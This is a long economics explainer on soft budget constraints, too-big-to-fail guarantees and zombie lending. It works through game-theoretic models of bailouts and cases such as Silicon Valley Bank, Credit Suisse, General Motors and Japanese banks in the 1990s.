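If a firm's cushion grows, its markup should rise. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), by Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger, estimates that the average markup of listed American firms rose from 21% above marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) in 1980 to 61% in 2016. The median markup hardly moved, so most firms did not gain a larger cushion. The average rose because firms with already high markups raised them further and because sales shifted towards such firms.

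A firm can charge a markup over marginal cost without earning a rent. In the model with different varieties of a product, every firm does this, because its markup only covers its fixed costs. De Loecker and colleagues found that overheads had risen too, but by less than markups, and that the average profit rate had increased from about 1% to 8% of sales. James Traina argued in 2018 that the result depends on which expenses count as variable. When he included marketing and management costs, most of the rise in markups disappeared, so the size of the increase in rents is still uncertain.

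Turnover data provide more direct evidence on selection. The rate at which American workers move between shrinking and growing businesses has fallen since the 1980s. *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* (2020), by Ryan Decker and colleagues, found that the shocks that make some businesses more productive and others less so had become more varied, but that businesses' employment responded less to them. A lack of shocks therefore does not explain the decline. Productive businesses now expand less than they would have in the past, and unproductive ones shrink less. Growing market power could cause this, since a firm with a large margin has less need to cut back when its productivity falls. Higher costs of hiring and firing would have a similar effect, and the turnover figures alone cannot distinguish the two.

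## Soft budget constraints: why a promise not to rescue fails

Market power makes customers pay for a firm's inefficiency. A firm without market power can be just as inefficient if someone else covers its losses. The economist János Kornai observed this in Hungary in the 1970s. The government had dropped most of its detailed production targets in 1968, and the managers of state firms were supposed to pursue profit. But firms that lost money year after year did not close. The state kept them going with subsidies or by other means, and their managers came to count on this help.

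Kornai called this a soft budget constraint, a term he first used in lectures in Stockholm in 1976, according to Guriev (2017), in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*. A firm with a hard budget constraint cannot survive lasting losses. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (1986) measured softness by how likely the firm thinks it is that someone else will pay for its overspending. Softness is therefore a matter of degree, and even a firm that has never received help can have a soft constraint.

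### What counts as soft

*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Maskin, Kornai and Roland, 2003) defines the problem in terms of an organisation that spends more than it earns and a supporting organisation that is willing to cover some or all of the gap. The harm comes when the first organisation expects this support and changes its behaviour as a result. Hospitals, banks and local governments can have soft budget constraints, as well as firms.

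Supporting organisations rescue firms for various reasons. A lender may hope to recover money it has already lent. Governments worry about unemployment, unrest and the next election, and may fear that one failure will bring down other firms. They may also feel a parent's responsibility for the firms they own. An official may want to hide a bad decision, or may have taken a bribe. Kornai particularly emphasised the parental motive, but a later paper, *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40*, argues that the state has stronger reasons for refusing to let its firms fail.

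The support comes in three forms. Fiscal support includes subsidies and tax relief. Credit support includes loans on easy terms and tolerance of late repayment. Indirect support, such as a tariff on imports or a ban on new competitors, doesn't require the government to give firms money, so it won't appear in a list of subsidies.

Not every payment to an organisation in trouble fits the definition. An insurance payout after a factory fire doesn't, because a contract fixed the amount in advance and the factory paid premiums for the cover. A rescue that nobody expected doesn't fit either, because it can't have influenced what the firm did beforehand, though it may influence what other firms do afterwards. Kornai (2014) stresses that single bailouts do not create the problem, which develops once firms come to expect rescue.

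Maskin and colleagues also claim that soft budget constraints alter natural selection in the economy, because survival no longer depends only on how a firm does in the market. Friedman mentioned this exception in passing when he described a losing business that survives on outside resources. But since market selection is weak even among unsupported firms, the loss of selection may not be the main harm. The expectation of rescue can also change how solvent firms behave, including many that will never need one.

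### The threat to close

Why would a government that dislikes paying for rescues keep doing so? Mark Schaffer described the basic difficulty in 1989 as a game between a firm and the authority above it. The manager first chooses how hard to work. If the firm then makes a loss, the government chooses whether to rescue it. These payoffs illustrate the idea:

| Manager's effort | Government's response | Manager's payoff | Government's payoff |
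|---|---|---|---|
| High | None needed | 2 | 4 |
| Low | Rescue | 3 | 1 |
| Low | Closure | 0 | 0 |

The government would like to threaten closure, because a manager who believed the threat would work hard. But after a year of low effort, closure gives the government 0 and rescue gives it 1, so it rescues the firm. The manager can predict this and makes little effort. The government ends up with 1, when a binding promise not to rescue would have given it 4 without any closures.

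Economists call this a commitment problem. Maskin and Xu (2001), in *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, point out that early models of this kind didn't explain why a planned economy should have more trouble with it than a market economy. Private banks also lend to firms that disappoint them and have reasons to lend to them again.

In *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) looked for the answer in how each economy organises credit. In their model, a manager asks a bank to fund a project. The manager knows whether the project is good or bad, but the bank doesn't. Either kind costs the bank 1 to set up. A good project finishes on time and makes a profit. A bad one has earned nothing by the end of the first stage, when the bank learns that it is bad. The bank can then close the project or spend another 1 to finish it.

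The original model gives a closed project no value. A more general version allows for some resale value and, since the funder may be a government, for benefits to other people. Let R be the money that comes back to the funder, B the manager's private benefit (such as perks or reputation) and E the benefit to everyone else, such as workers who keep their jobs. The letter p marks a bad ("poor") project that the funder pays to finish, and L marks one that it liquidates. A funder that counts all these benefits equally has a soft budget problem when two conditions hold:

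Rp + Bp + Ep − 1 > RL + BL

Rp + Bp + Ep − 2 < 0

The first condition means that once the set-up money is spent, finishing the project is better than closing it. The second means that the project was not worth starting.

Suppose Rp = 1.2, Bp = 0.3, Ep = 0.1, RL = 0.5 and BL = −0.2. Finishing the project yields 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 − 1 = 0.6, and closing it yields 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the funder pays. But the project as a whole has cost 2 and produced benefits of 1.6, a loss of 0.4. Counting both stages, the possible outcomes are:

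| | Funder's money | Manager | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never started | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Started and closed | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.7 |
| Started and rescued | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

The rescue is sensible when the funder decides on it, because a total loss of 0.4 is better than one of 0.7. The funder's mistake was starting the project, which it did because it couldn't tell a bad project from a good one. The funder needs the manager to hold back a bad project, but a manager who expects a rescue has no reason to.

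In this example, a bank that cared only about its own money would close the project and lose 0.5 rather than lend again and lose 0.8. A funder would rescue the project only if it valued benefits to other people more than half as much as its own money. If the resale value were below 0.2, however, even a purely selfish bank would do better by lending again. Soft budgets are therefore more likely when the money has gone into things with little second-hand value, such as a half-built plant or a research team's unfinished work.

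### How likely a rescue has to be

A manager with a bad project gains 0.3 from a rescue and loses 0.2 from a closure. If q is the probability of rescue, applying for money is worthwhile when

0.3q − 0.2(1 − q) > 0

which gives q > 0.4. The government doesn't have to close every failing project to deter bad applications, but it does have to close at least 60% of them.

Closing some failing projects can be worse than rescuing them all. If the government closes half, managers still submit all their bad projects. It loses 0.4 on each project it rescues and 0.7 on each it closes, so the average loss is 0.55, compared with 0.4 if it rescued every one. As a government gradually becomes stricter, its losses therefore rise at first, and they don't fall until it crosses the threshold at which managers stop submitting bad projects. If managers differed in how much they fear closure, the change would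 be less abrupt, but closures might still increase for a time while behaviour hardly improved.

The model has only one round, but a government that deals with many firms might close one project to deter others from proposing bad ones. In the example, closing a project costs 0.3 more than rescuing it, and each bad project deterred saves 0.4, so deterring one would be enough to cover the loss. However, the loss is immediate and visible, while the benefit is hard to see, because it consists of applications that are never made, and it may come under a different minister.

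Punishing managers more severely would also help. If they lost 0.6 from closure, they would submit a bad project only if the probability of rescue was above two thirds. But Dewatripont and Maskin note that a threat of legal punishment isn't very credible if the same manager is needed to finish the project. They also consider paying managers to withdraw before spending the money, but the payment would attract people with hopeless projects, whom the bank could otherwise have caught and turned away.

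A funder can instead rescue the organisation without rescuing the people who run it. Guriev notes that chief executives lost their jobs and shareholders were wiped out in the bailouts after the 2008 financial crisis, unlike in the classic socialist ones. If a rescue leaves managers worse off than if they had never started a project, they won't start bad projects even when rescue is certain. But managers who expect dismissal have a reason to hide their losses. Maskin and Xu describe a model by Philippe Aghion, Patrick Bolton and Steven Fries in which bank managers hide losses by renewing bad loans.

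### What managers do when they expect help

The simplest effect of an expected rescue is that managers make less effort. Suppose a manager could avoid a loss of 20 by reorganising the firm, but the firm would have to pay the manager an extra 10 to make the effort worthwhile. If the firm bears its own losses, it gains 10 from the reorganisation. If it expects outsiders to cover 70% of the loss, it would spend 10 to save only 6, so the reorganisation doesn't happen. This fits the iron ore mines, which changed their work rules only when they faced closure.

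Soft constraints also weaken a firm's response to prices. If a firm pays a price p for a unit of energy and expects others to cover the cost with probability q, its expected cost is (1 − q)p. If q is 0.8, a price increase of 10 raises the firm's expected cost by only 2. A price rise that should make firms economise therefore has little effect on them, and the same is true of a rise in interest rates, the price of capital.

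For the same reason, these firms want too many inputs. A new factory that does well brings its managers credit and a larger organisation, and if it does badly someone else pays. Kornai saw this as one cause of the chronic shortages in socialist economies, because firms that don't worry about cost will compete for whatever is available. In a 1994 model that Maskin and Xu summarise, Yingyi Qian suggested that shortages could also be deliberate. A planner who can't refuse money to bad projects might keep prices low so that goods run out. The manager of a bad project could then get a second loan but not the materials to finish it, which would make the project less attractive from the start. Consumers would also face the shortages, but might still be better off than if they had to compete with bad projects for scarce goods.

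Guriev describes a "bailout tax" that supported firms impose on firms with hard budget constraints. State firms that expect a rescue are willing to bid high for workers and capital, so private firms have to pay more for both. In Guriev's model, the surviving state firms can end up larger and more profitable than the surviving private ones, even though the average private firm is better run. Comparing survivors would then make the supported firms look efficient when they were only better able to survive.

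### Spreading the money among several funders

Dewatripont and Maskin argue that market economies have harder budget constraints because no single lender controls all the money. If a bank has only enough capital for the first stage of a bad project, it has to bring in a second bank to finish it, which makes a rescue less attractive to everyone.

The reason is supervision. Suppose a bad project, once finished, pays 3.75 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The first bank can raise the chance of success by supervising the project closely, which costs about 2.34 times the square of that chance. A bank that funded both stages would supervise enough to make the chance 80%. It would expect to receive 3.00 and spend 1.50 on supervision, leaving 1.50. Finishing the project costs only 1, so the bank would pay for it, even though the whole project costs 2.

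Now suppose a second bank has to provide the last 1 and can't see how well the first has supervised. If it believed in the 80% chance, it would ask for 1.25 if the project succeeds, which returns its money on average. But the first bank would then keep only 2.50 of the 3.75, and would supervise just enough for a 53% chance. Expecting that, the second bank would ask for 1.88, and the first would supervise just enough for a 40% chance. The second would then ask for 2.50, and the chance would fall to 27%. At that chance, the second bank would need the full 3.75 to break even on average, which would leave the first bank no reason to supervise. So the second bank refuses to lend. Managers of bad projects can foresee this and don't apply.

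The funders can't arrange a rescue that is worth making, so none of them has to be strict. For Dewatripont and Maskin, how much money a lender has available matters more than its total size, and a state that can print money is the extreme case. If the single lender also cares about the manager's welfare, it becomes more willing to rescue, and the difference between the two systems grows.

Having several funders can also make a rescue harder when each can refuse new money, because they have to agree on its terms. In a model by Haizhou Huang and Chenggang Xu, two investors each hold private information about how best to continue a troubled project, and each has a reason to misreport it. If no agreement makes good use of what they know, they may prefer to liquidate. But adding people to the decision makes a rescue easier when each can prevent a closure. In David Li's 1992 model of public ownership,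 the bank and the firm both have a say, and refinancing goes ahead if either wants it.

Budget constraints can also harden when a government has better uses for its money. Maskin and Xu describe work by Qian and Gérard Roland in which local governments compete for outside investment by building roads and other infrastructure. A bailout leaves them less money for this, so they give up more by rescuing a firm. Erik Berglöf and Roland make a similar argument about banks, which are less tempted to refinance bad projects when they have good new ones to fund. The effect can also run the other way, because refinancing old failures leaves less money for new projects.

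All these remedies depend on the funders being separate in practice. If ten banks expect the same government to make up their losses, they may act like one bank with a great deal of money. Berglöf and Roland showed how a bank can keep bad borrowers in business to collect government support for itself. Firms can also undermine a restriction on bank lending by giving each other credit. In a model by Enrico Perotti, firms keep selling to customers who can't pay, and when enough firms are insolvent at once, they can expect the government to rescue them together. Tightening credit can then reduce restructuring instead of encouraging it.

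Dispersed funding also has a drawback when it works as intended, because some excellent projects are slow. Dewatripont and Maskin add to the model a long and very profitable project that the bank can't tell apart from a bad one halfway through. If small banks never refinance, capable managers choose quicker and less valuable projects. Any manager who asks for more money then probably has a bad project, so the banks are right to refuse. Suppose 90% of managers are capable, and can earn 0.2 on a quick project or 1 on a slow one. With small banks, the average return is 0.18 per manager. Large banks would also fund the bad projects, but even if each of those lost its full cost of 2, the average would be 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The economy can still get stuck with small banks and quick projects, however few bad managers there are.

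So a hard budget constraint selects partly for speed, and a quick project can survive without being efficient. Dewatripont and Maskin thought this might explain why German and Japanese companies, with their close ties to large banks, seemed to take a longer view than American and British ones. They called the model highly stylised, and the comparison is only suggestive. Japanese banks' continued lending looked less like patience once many of their borrowers could not repay.

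### Research that is too early to judge

Stopping bad projects is especially important in research, where nobody knows at the start which ideas will work. Qian and Xu (1998), in *Innovation and Bureaucracy under Soft and Hard Budget Constraints*, compared two ways of choosing projects. A funder can start many and drop the disappointing ones, or it can have experts examine the proposals beforehand. A funder with a soft budget constraint can't rely on dropping projects later, so it has to screen them in advance.

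In the model, a project goes through a research stage and then a more expensive development stage. Suppose these cost 1 and 3, and a finished project earns 5 on average. Some projects turn out to need another 3 to finish. These cost 7 in total, so they aren't worth starting, but once the first 4 is spent, it makes sense to spend 3 more to earn 5.

The inventor learns which type of project it is after the research stage, before the funder does. If a rescue is unlikely, the inventor stops an expensive project there and the loss is 1. If a rescue is certain, the inventor carries on and the loss is 2. Suppose 60% of projects are ordinary and earn 1 each, and the other 40% are expensive. The average project then gains 0.2 under a hard budget constraint and loses 0.2 under a soft one, so the same set of ideas is worth funding only under the hard constraint.

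Screening proposals can reduce the losses from soft budget constraints, but it takes time and rejects some good ideas. Qian and Xu find that the damage increases as prior knowledge gets worse, because experts then have little information for judging proposals. The damage also increases when the research stage is cheap, because that is when trying ideas and dropping the failures works best. A centralised economy may also run fewer competing projects on the same problem, particularly when the outcome is very uncertain.

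They argue that this explains why centralised economies did badly in computers but not in nuclear technology or aerospace. Engineers understood the physics behind rockets well enough for a committee to choose sensibly between designs, but early computing was too new for that. The pattern fits this explanation, but the industries also differed in other ways. Rockets and nuclear weapons had exceptional political priority, and computers improved partly by serving large numbers of commercial customers, which the Soviet economy lacked.

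The broadest evidence has the same weakness. In *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm*, Xu, Guo and colleagues cite a count by Kornai in which 86 of the 87 revolutionary innovations made during the Soviet Union's existence came from capitalist economies, but soft budgets are only one of many differences between the two systems. The Soviet state could also sometimes stop a project despite the money it had already spent, as it did in 1939 when it ended its research on steam engines for aircraft.

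The model also applies outside socialist states. A large company that pays for all its own research can have the same difficulty abandoning a project. Maskin and Xu suggest that this is one reason to fund risky research through several independent investors, as venture capital often does, and to keep safer projects inside the firm.

### When the rescuer doesn't want to stop

In all these models, the funder would welcome being unable to rescue firms. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny gave a political explanation in 1994 that doesn't need this assumption. In their account, politicians want firms to do things that lose money, especially to employ more people than they need, and use subsidies to get them to do it.

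Suppose a firm employs 200 unnecessary workers at a cost of 6 million a year. A politician who values their votes offers the firm a taxpayer-funded subsidy of 7 million. The manager gains 1 million, and the politician gets the jobs without paying for them personally. The firm is inefficient because the politician wants it to be, not because a promise has failed. Neither the politician nor the manager would welcome a rule that prevented the payment.

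Maskin and Xu reply that the commitment model can include political motives. Caring about employment as well as profit raises a government's gain from finishing a bad project, as the 0.1 for other people does in the worked example, and so makes the government more likely to finish it. This describes a government that rescues a failing factory to save jobs and wishes the factory had been better run, but not a politician who would arrange the overstaffing again next year. Maskin and Xu themselves wrote that nobody had yet developed a full political theory of soft budget constraints.

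Some of Kornai's readers think the formal models lost something important. Vahabi (2024), in *Janos Kornai’s Intellectual Legacy*, argues that Kornai first tied the soft budget constraint to particular institutions but ended with a concept that did not depend on them. In *Soft Budget Constraint Reconsidered* (2025), Vahabi adds that the idea hides transfers of income across the whole economy. The criticism has some force against the one-project models, which leave out where the rescue money comes from and who decides whom to tax. But the general version is more useful for studying market selection, since a bank, a parent company and a ministry can all keep a weak firm alive.

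A government with a commitment problem should want to spread credit among independent lenders or pass a law against bailouts. A government that is buying jobs has no reason to do either, and if someone else imposes the law, it will look for a way round it. The timing of the money may help distinguish the two explanations. Help that follows an unexpected failure fits the commitment explanation, while a regular subsidy to an overstaffed firm, agreed in advance, fits the political one better. Many real cases probably involve both.

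Guriev describes a situation in between, in which the politician at the top wants failing firms closed but the official who supervises them doesn't. The official gets a bonus only if the firm succeeds. Closing the firm after a bad year would rule out the bonus, so the official gives the firm more public money, because even a small chance of recovery is better than none. The politician knows this may happen, but still needs the bonus to make the official put any effort into the firm. Guriev recommends more transparent accounts for state firms and a ban on preferential bailouts, similar to the European Union's rules on state aid. Guriev concedes that officials will try to get round such a ban, but argues that the stricter it is, the harder bailouts will be to arrange and the fewer there will be.

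## Too-big-to-fail guarantees

A government may find it especially hard to refuse a rescue when a firm's failure would harm many others. If creditors expect a rescue, the firm has a too-big-to-fail guarantee, which is usually unwritten. The firm benefits long before it gets into trouble, because creditors who expect to be repaid regardless will lend at lower interest rates and watch the firm less closely.

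In 1984 the US government rescued a large bank, Continental Illinois, and a banking regulator named 11 banks as too big to fail. *The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2022) cites a study that found that shareholders in the named banks gained. Since then, American authorities have usually avoided saying whom they would save, to keep creditors careful. In 2008 they rescued the insurer AIG but let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail.

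### What the guarantee is worth

Creditors charge a bank extra interest to cover the risk that it won't repay them. CORE Econ's *Too big to fail*, part of an online economics textbook, breaks down the saving from an expected rescue:

saving = chance of distress × chance of rescue if in distress × (share lost without a rescue − share lost with one)

Suppose a bank has a 1.25% chance of getting into distress each year, and its creditors would then lose half their money unless the government rescued them in full. If they think a rescue is 80% likely, their expected annual loss falls by 0.0125 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.5 percentage points. On $400 billion of debt, that is worth $2 billion a year, even if the government never spends anything.

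| Yearly chance of distress | Extra interest, no rescue expected | Extra interest, rescue 80% likely | Yearly saving on $400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 0.625 points | 0.125 points | $2 billion |
| 2.5% | 1.25 points | 0.25 points | $4 billion |
| 5% | 2.5 points | 0.5 points | $8 billion |

If the bank doubles its risk from 1.25% to 2.5%, its annual interest bill rises by $0.5 billion, compared with $2.5 billion without the guarantee. Creditors therefore do much less to discourage risk, and the guarantee becomes more valuable as the bank becomes riskier.

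The saving can also help the bank grow. If the bank has $40 billion of shareholders' money and keeps the whole $2 billion, its capital grows by an extra 5 percentage points a year, and its lending can grow by the same amount without increasing its debt relative to its capital. Among the new American firms that Dosi and colleagues studied, a firm twice as productive as another grew only about 2 percentage points faster. Banks are very different from those tiny businesses, and some of the saving would go to staff, customers or dividends, but a guarantee of this size could easily affect growth more than an ordinary difference in efficiency does.

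### Why it rewards size and connections

The chance of rescue depends on how much damage a failure would do. Size is the usual but imperfect proxy for that damage. Acharya and colleagues note that a large manager of mutual funds might fail without much harm, while the failure of a much smaller mortgage insurer could strain the whole financial system. A bank can therefore make its rescue more likely by growing, or by borrowing from and lending to so many others that its failure would hurt them.

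A bank can also merge to become large enough for creditors to expect a rescue. Suppose two banks each have $200 billion of debt, and creditors expect rescues only for banks with at least $400 billion. Merging saves them $2 billion a year in interest. Even if the combined bank costs $1.5 billion a year more to run than the two did separately, its owners gain $0.5 billion a year.

Several studies cited by Acharya and colleagues found that buyers paid higher premiums in larger bank mergers, and that the interest on a merged bank's bonds tended to fall when the merger made it too big to fail. These findings are consistent with too-big-to-fail guarantees, but some of the fall in interest could have come from diversification, since a bank with more kinds of business is less likely to fail.

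Since the financial crisis, however, some firms have tried to avoid being classed as systemically important, because the label brings stricter regulation. The insurer MetLife sued successfully to have the label removed, and General Electric reorganised to become smaller. A firm will want the label only if the guarantee is worth more to it than the cost of complying with the rules.

### Measuring the advantage

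Nobody can observe what a big bank would pay to borrow if creditors expected no rescue. Big banks may also borrow cheaply because they are diversified or because their bonds are easy to sell. Estimates of how much the expected rescue lowers their borrowing costs therefore vary widely. CORE Econ reports 106 estimates from 19 studies, ranging from about zero to 3.5 percentage points.

Acharya and colleagues studied how strongly the interest on a firm's bonds responds to its risk, using American bonds traded between 1990 and 2020. They measured risk mainly by how far the value of a firm's assets stood above its debts, relative to how much that value fluctuated. Up to 2011, a 10% increase in risk raised the average financial firm's spread (the interest it paid above the rate on government bonds) by 4.6%. For the largest tenth of financial firms, it raised the spread by only 0.85%. Spreads did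 not respond as weakly to risk for financial firms just below the largest tenth or for large firms outside finance, so general advantages of size are an unlikely explanation.

In testimony to the US Senate, Anginer (2014) estimated that the advantage averaged about 0.3 percentage points between 1990 and 2012, worth about $30 billion a year to the largest institutions combined. In 2009 it exceeded 1 percentage point and was worth over $150 billion.

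Even during the crisis, creditors did not treat the unwritten guarantee as certain. The US government formally guaranteed some new bank bonds for a fee, and Acharya and colleagues compared these with other bonds from the same 16 companies. Spreads on the formally guaranteed bonds were about 90% lower.

The Government Accountability Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, tested how much estimates of large banks' borrowing advantage depend on the method. Its report *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014) used 42 statistical models to compare borrowing costs for banking groups with $1 trillion in assets and otherwise similar groups with $10 billion. For 2008, all the models showed the larger groups paying less, by 0.17 to 6.3 percentage points. For 2013, the estimates ranged from 1.96 points less to 0.63 points more, and 30 models showed the larger groups paying more.

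The advantage may seem to have disappeared mainly because markets were calm. When GAO recalculated the 2013 results with credit risk at its 2008 level, most models again showed that large groups would pay less. The formula gives the same pattern, because an expected rescue is worth little while distress seems unlikely. A small advantage in a good year is therefore weak evidence that creditors have stopped expecting rescues.

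### Making creditors pay

After 2008, governments tried to let large banks fail without a bailout. They created resolution regimes, legal procedures that let the authorities take over a failing bank, keep its essential services running and impose losses on its investors. The main tool is a bail-in, which cancels some of the bank's debt or converts it into shares. Large banks must now issue enough debt that can be treated this way to absorb heavy losses, and they must plan for their own failure. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced much of this.

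Defenders of the reforms argue that they have restored market discipline, and bond prices partly support this. In data from 2012 to 2020, Acharya and colleagues no longer found that the largest firms' spreads responded less to risk than other firms' did. But they measured percentage changes in spreads, and in the table above, doubling the risk doubles the extra interest whether or not creditors expect a rescue, so equal percentage responses don't show that the guarantee has gone.

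Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025) found in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* that, at the same risk of insolvency, the largest American banks paid roughly 170% more for large-scale borrowing after the crisis than before it. According to *Still too big to fail?* (2025), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, market prices before the crisis implied only about a 5% chance that a large insolvent bank would not be rescued. This chance rose to around 10% afterwards and later to as much as 20%. The chance of a rescue estimated with the model still averages about 87%.

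An earlier version of the same research gave very different probabilities. Duffie (2020), in *Still Too Big to Fail?*, reported that the chance of a rescue had fallen from 65% to about 20%. But both versions imply a similar rise in the extra interest big banks pay at a given risk. In the simple formula, that extra interest is proportional to the chance of no rescue, which rose from 35% to 80% in the earlier version and from 5% to about 13% in the later one. Either change would make the extra interest between two and three times as high. So creditors probably charge big banks much more for risk than they used to, but it seems impossible to tell from bond prices whether they now expect a rescue.

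The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, compared several methods across countries in *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020), a consultation draft. It found that large banks' funding advantage had fallen since 2012 but was still at least as high as before the crisis. The draft also counted at least eight cases since 2016 in which governments used public money to support troubled banks, usually after shareholders had taken losses. The Board's final evaluation (2021) concluded that markets seemed to find the reforms credible and that society had gained from them overall, but its evidence was mostly indirect because few banks had gone through resolution.

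Acharya and colleagues found that large firms' spreads reacted no differently from small firms' spreads to the government's emergency measures during the market turmoil of March 2020. Those measures supported the whole economy, so the result is a weak test of whether investors expected the government to rescue large firms in particular. The Financial Stability Board's technical supplement, *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2021), accepts that investors may have trusted the banks' own strength or counted on further public support.

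The largest banks' growth has also slowed. Duffie attributes this to the loss of cheap funding, and CORE Econ shows these banks' share of lending falling. Stricter capital rules could also have slowed their growth. Either way, the guarantee seems to distort growth less than it did before 2008.

*Twelve years after the financial crisis*, a critical reply to the Board in 2021, argued that resolving a very large bank was still not viable because governments would not accept the political consequences of a bail-in. In 2023, governments had to decide whether to accept those consequences.

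### The bank failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. It had about $209 billion in assets and was not on the international list of systemically important banks. Over 90% of its deposits were above the $250,000 federal insurance limit, so its larger customers should have expected losses.

Within two days, the US government promised to repay every depositor in full because it feared that customers would otherwise withdraw their money from other regional banks. It removed the senior managers and did not protect shareholders or bondholders. It charged other banks for the cost of covering the uninsured deposits. The bank's owners and bondholders therefore faced discipline, but its depositors, who were its biggest group of creditors, did not. Government guarantees were not limited to the very largest banks.

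The episode also strengthened the largest banks. In 2014, a company treasurer had told GAO that her company might respond to strained markets by moving deposits out of regional banks that it expected the government to let fail. Many depositors did this in March 2023, and some of the money went to the largest banks. When another regional bank, First Republic, failed in May, regulators sold it to JPMorgan Chase, already the largest bank in the country.

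Credit Suisse was a much more direct test, because it was on the international list and had a resolution plan. Later in March 2023, the Swiss authorities set the plan aside and arranged for its rival UBS to buy the bank. The state guaranteed up to 9 billion Swiss francs of losses, and the central bank offered very large emergency loans. UBS gave up the loss guarantee that August without using it.

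Credit Suisse's shareholders received about 3 billion francs in UBS shares, although the authorities wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds. Normally shareholders lose everything before bondholders lose anything. Holders of the ordinary bonds that the authorities could have converted into shares lost nothing. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the write-off had no legal basis, and the regulator appealed.

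International regulators who reviewed the episode judged the resolution framework sound and thought a bail-in would have been possible. The Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said soon after the sale that a bail-in would have been legal but would have done considerable economic damage. This is the commitment problem again, since a government that can impose losses may not be willing to. The sale also left Switzerland with one bank whose balance sheet was about twice the size of the national economy.

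So the reforms have made creditors more likely to bear losses, but not certain to. The estimates by Berndt and colleagues cannot show how the events of 2023 changed expectations, because the study ends in 2022, as one of them told the Australian National University.

### General Motors and Chrysler

Governments also rescue large firms outside finance. The American Action Forum's testimony *Examining the GAO Report on Expectations of Government Support* (2014) described American rescues as erratic, with small and non-financial firms among the beneficiaries. It argued that this history makes any subsidy for the largest banks hard to isolate.

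General Motors and Chrysler were running out of cash in late 2008, and private lenders were unwilling to finance even an orderly bankruptcy. The Bush administration lent them money that December on condition that they produce plans to become viable. In March 2009 the Obama administration rejected both plans. It made GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resign and gave Chrysler 30 days to agree on a partnership with the Italian car maker Fiat. Both companies then went through bankruptcy with government funding.

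The US Treasury put about $50 billion into GM and recovered about $39 billion. It put about $12 billion into Chrysler and recovered all but about $1 billion. Including support for suppliers and the companies' finance arms, the Treasury spent just under $80 billion and lost about $9 billion.

GM's old shareholders lost their entire investment. Its bondholders exchanged about $27 billion of debt for a tenth of the new company and the right to buy more shares. Chrysler's owners, the investment firm Cerberus and the German car maker Daimler, lost their stakes, and its main lenders got back about 29 cents on the dollar. GM dropped the Pontiac, Saturn and Hummer brands and sold Saab. Both companies closed factories and cut their dealer networks, and the union accepted lower pay for new workers.

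Critics objected that the union's health fund for retired workers did better than other creditors. At Chrysler, the fund received a majority stake, although the main lenders had a stronger legal claim. The rescue imposed heavy losses, but politics influenced how the government divided them.

### Rescuing the business or its owners

All four of these rescues kept the business going in some form, but they differed in who took the losses:

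| | Shareholders | Creditors | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | Lost everything | Depositors repaid, bondholders unprotected | Sold to another bank |
| Credit Suisse | Kept about 3 billion francs | Riskiest bonds written off, the rest honoured | Absorbed by UBS |
| General Motors | Lost everything | Bondholders took heavy losses | Continued, but smaller |
| Chrysler | Lost everything | Main lenders took heavy losses | Continued under Fiat's management |

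Saving only a firm's operations interferes with selection by keeping open a business that might have closed. But investors still lose their money, so they have reason to choose their next firm more carefully, and new owners can replace the managers. Saving the owners does more damage, because the people who backed the failed strategy keep control and have reason to take similar risks again. Chrysler had also been rescued this way in 1980, when federal loan guarantees saved the company and left its shareholders in place. They did well when it recovered.

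Wiping out a failed bank's shareholders does not remove the benefit of a guarantee if creditors are repaid. Duffie describes this combination as the usual outcome of the 2008 bank rescues, although many shareholders in the United States kept their stakes because the Treasury bought new shares in banks without cancelling the old ones. The bank in the first example saves $2 billion a year on borrowing. If it fails after ten years, its owners may lose their $40 billion, but the bank will already have saved $20 billion, which it could have used to expand or pay dividends. It would have paid interest rates that fully reflected its risk during those years only if creditors had expected to bear losses when it failed.

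Rescuing a firm's operations still disadvantages its competitors. If GM and Chrysler had closed, other car makers could have taken over their customers and perhaps some of their factories. Instead they faced two rivals that had shed much of their debt. Ford, which took no money from the rescue programme, urged Congress to help because it bought parts from many of the same suppliers and feared those suppliers would fail too.

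## Zombie lending

A bank can keep a failing firm open by renewing a loan that the firm will probably never repay. Firms that cannot service their debts from their earnings and survive on this kind of leniency are called zombie firms. Such lending is much less visible than the rescues of General Motors and Credit Suisse, which were public decisions that anyone could criticise.

Economists developed the idea of zombie lending to explain why Japan's economy stagnated in the 1990s. Japanese share prices fell by about 60% within three years of their 1989 peak. Commercial land, which had secured many bank loans, lost about half its value in the ten years after 1992. Many borrowers could no longer repay, but their banks often kept lending to them.

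### Why a bank renews a bad loan

A bank that admits a borrower can't repay has to record a loss, which reduces its capital. International rules require a bank's capital to be at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) describes how the rules favoured leniency. Japanese banks usually had to set aside 70% of the value of a loan they classed as at risk, but no more than 15% if they restructured it on easier terms.

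Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 1,000 and capital of 90, and one borrower can't repay a loan of 50. Classing the loan as at risk costs the bank 35 and leaves its capital at about 5.5% of assets, well below the minimum. Restructuring the loan costs at most 7.5 and leaves about 8.3%. The bank could also lend the borrower enough to pay the interest, so that the old loan appears to be in good order. Economists call this evergreening. At an interest rate of 2%, it takes only 1 a year in new lending.

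In the earlier refinancing models, a lender pays to finish a bad project because it expects to recover more than it would by closing the project. A bank short of capital may keep lending to gain time, even when it expects to lose more by doing so. This requires lenient regulators, which Japan had. In 1997 its finance ministry was still insisting that the banks would need no public money.

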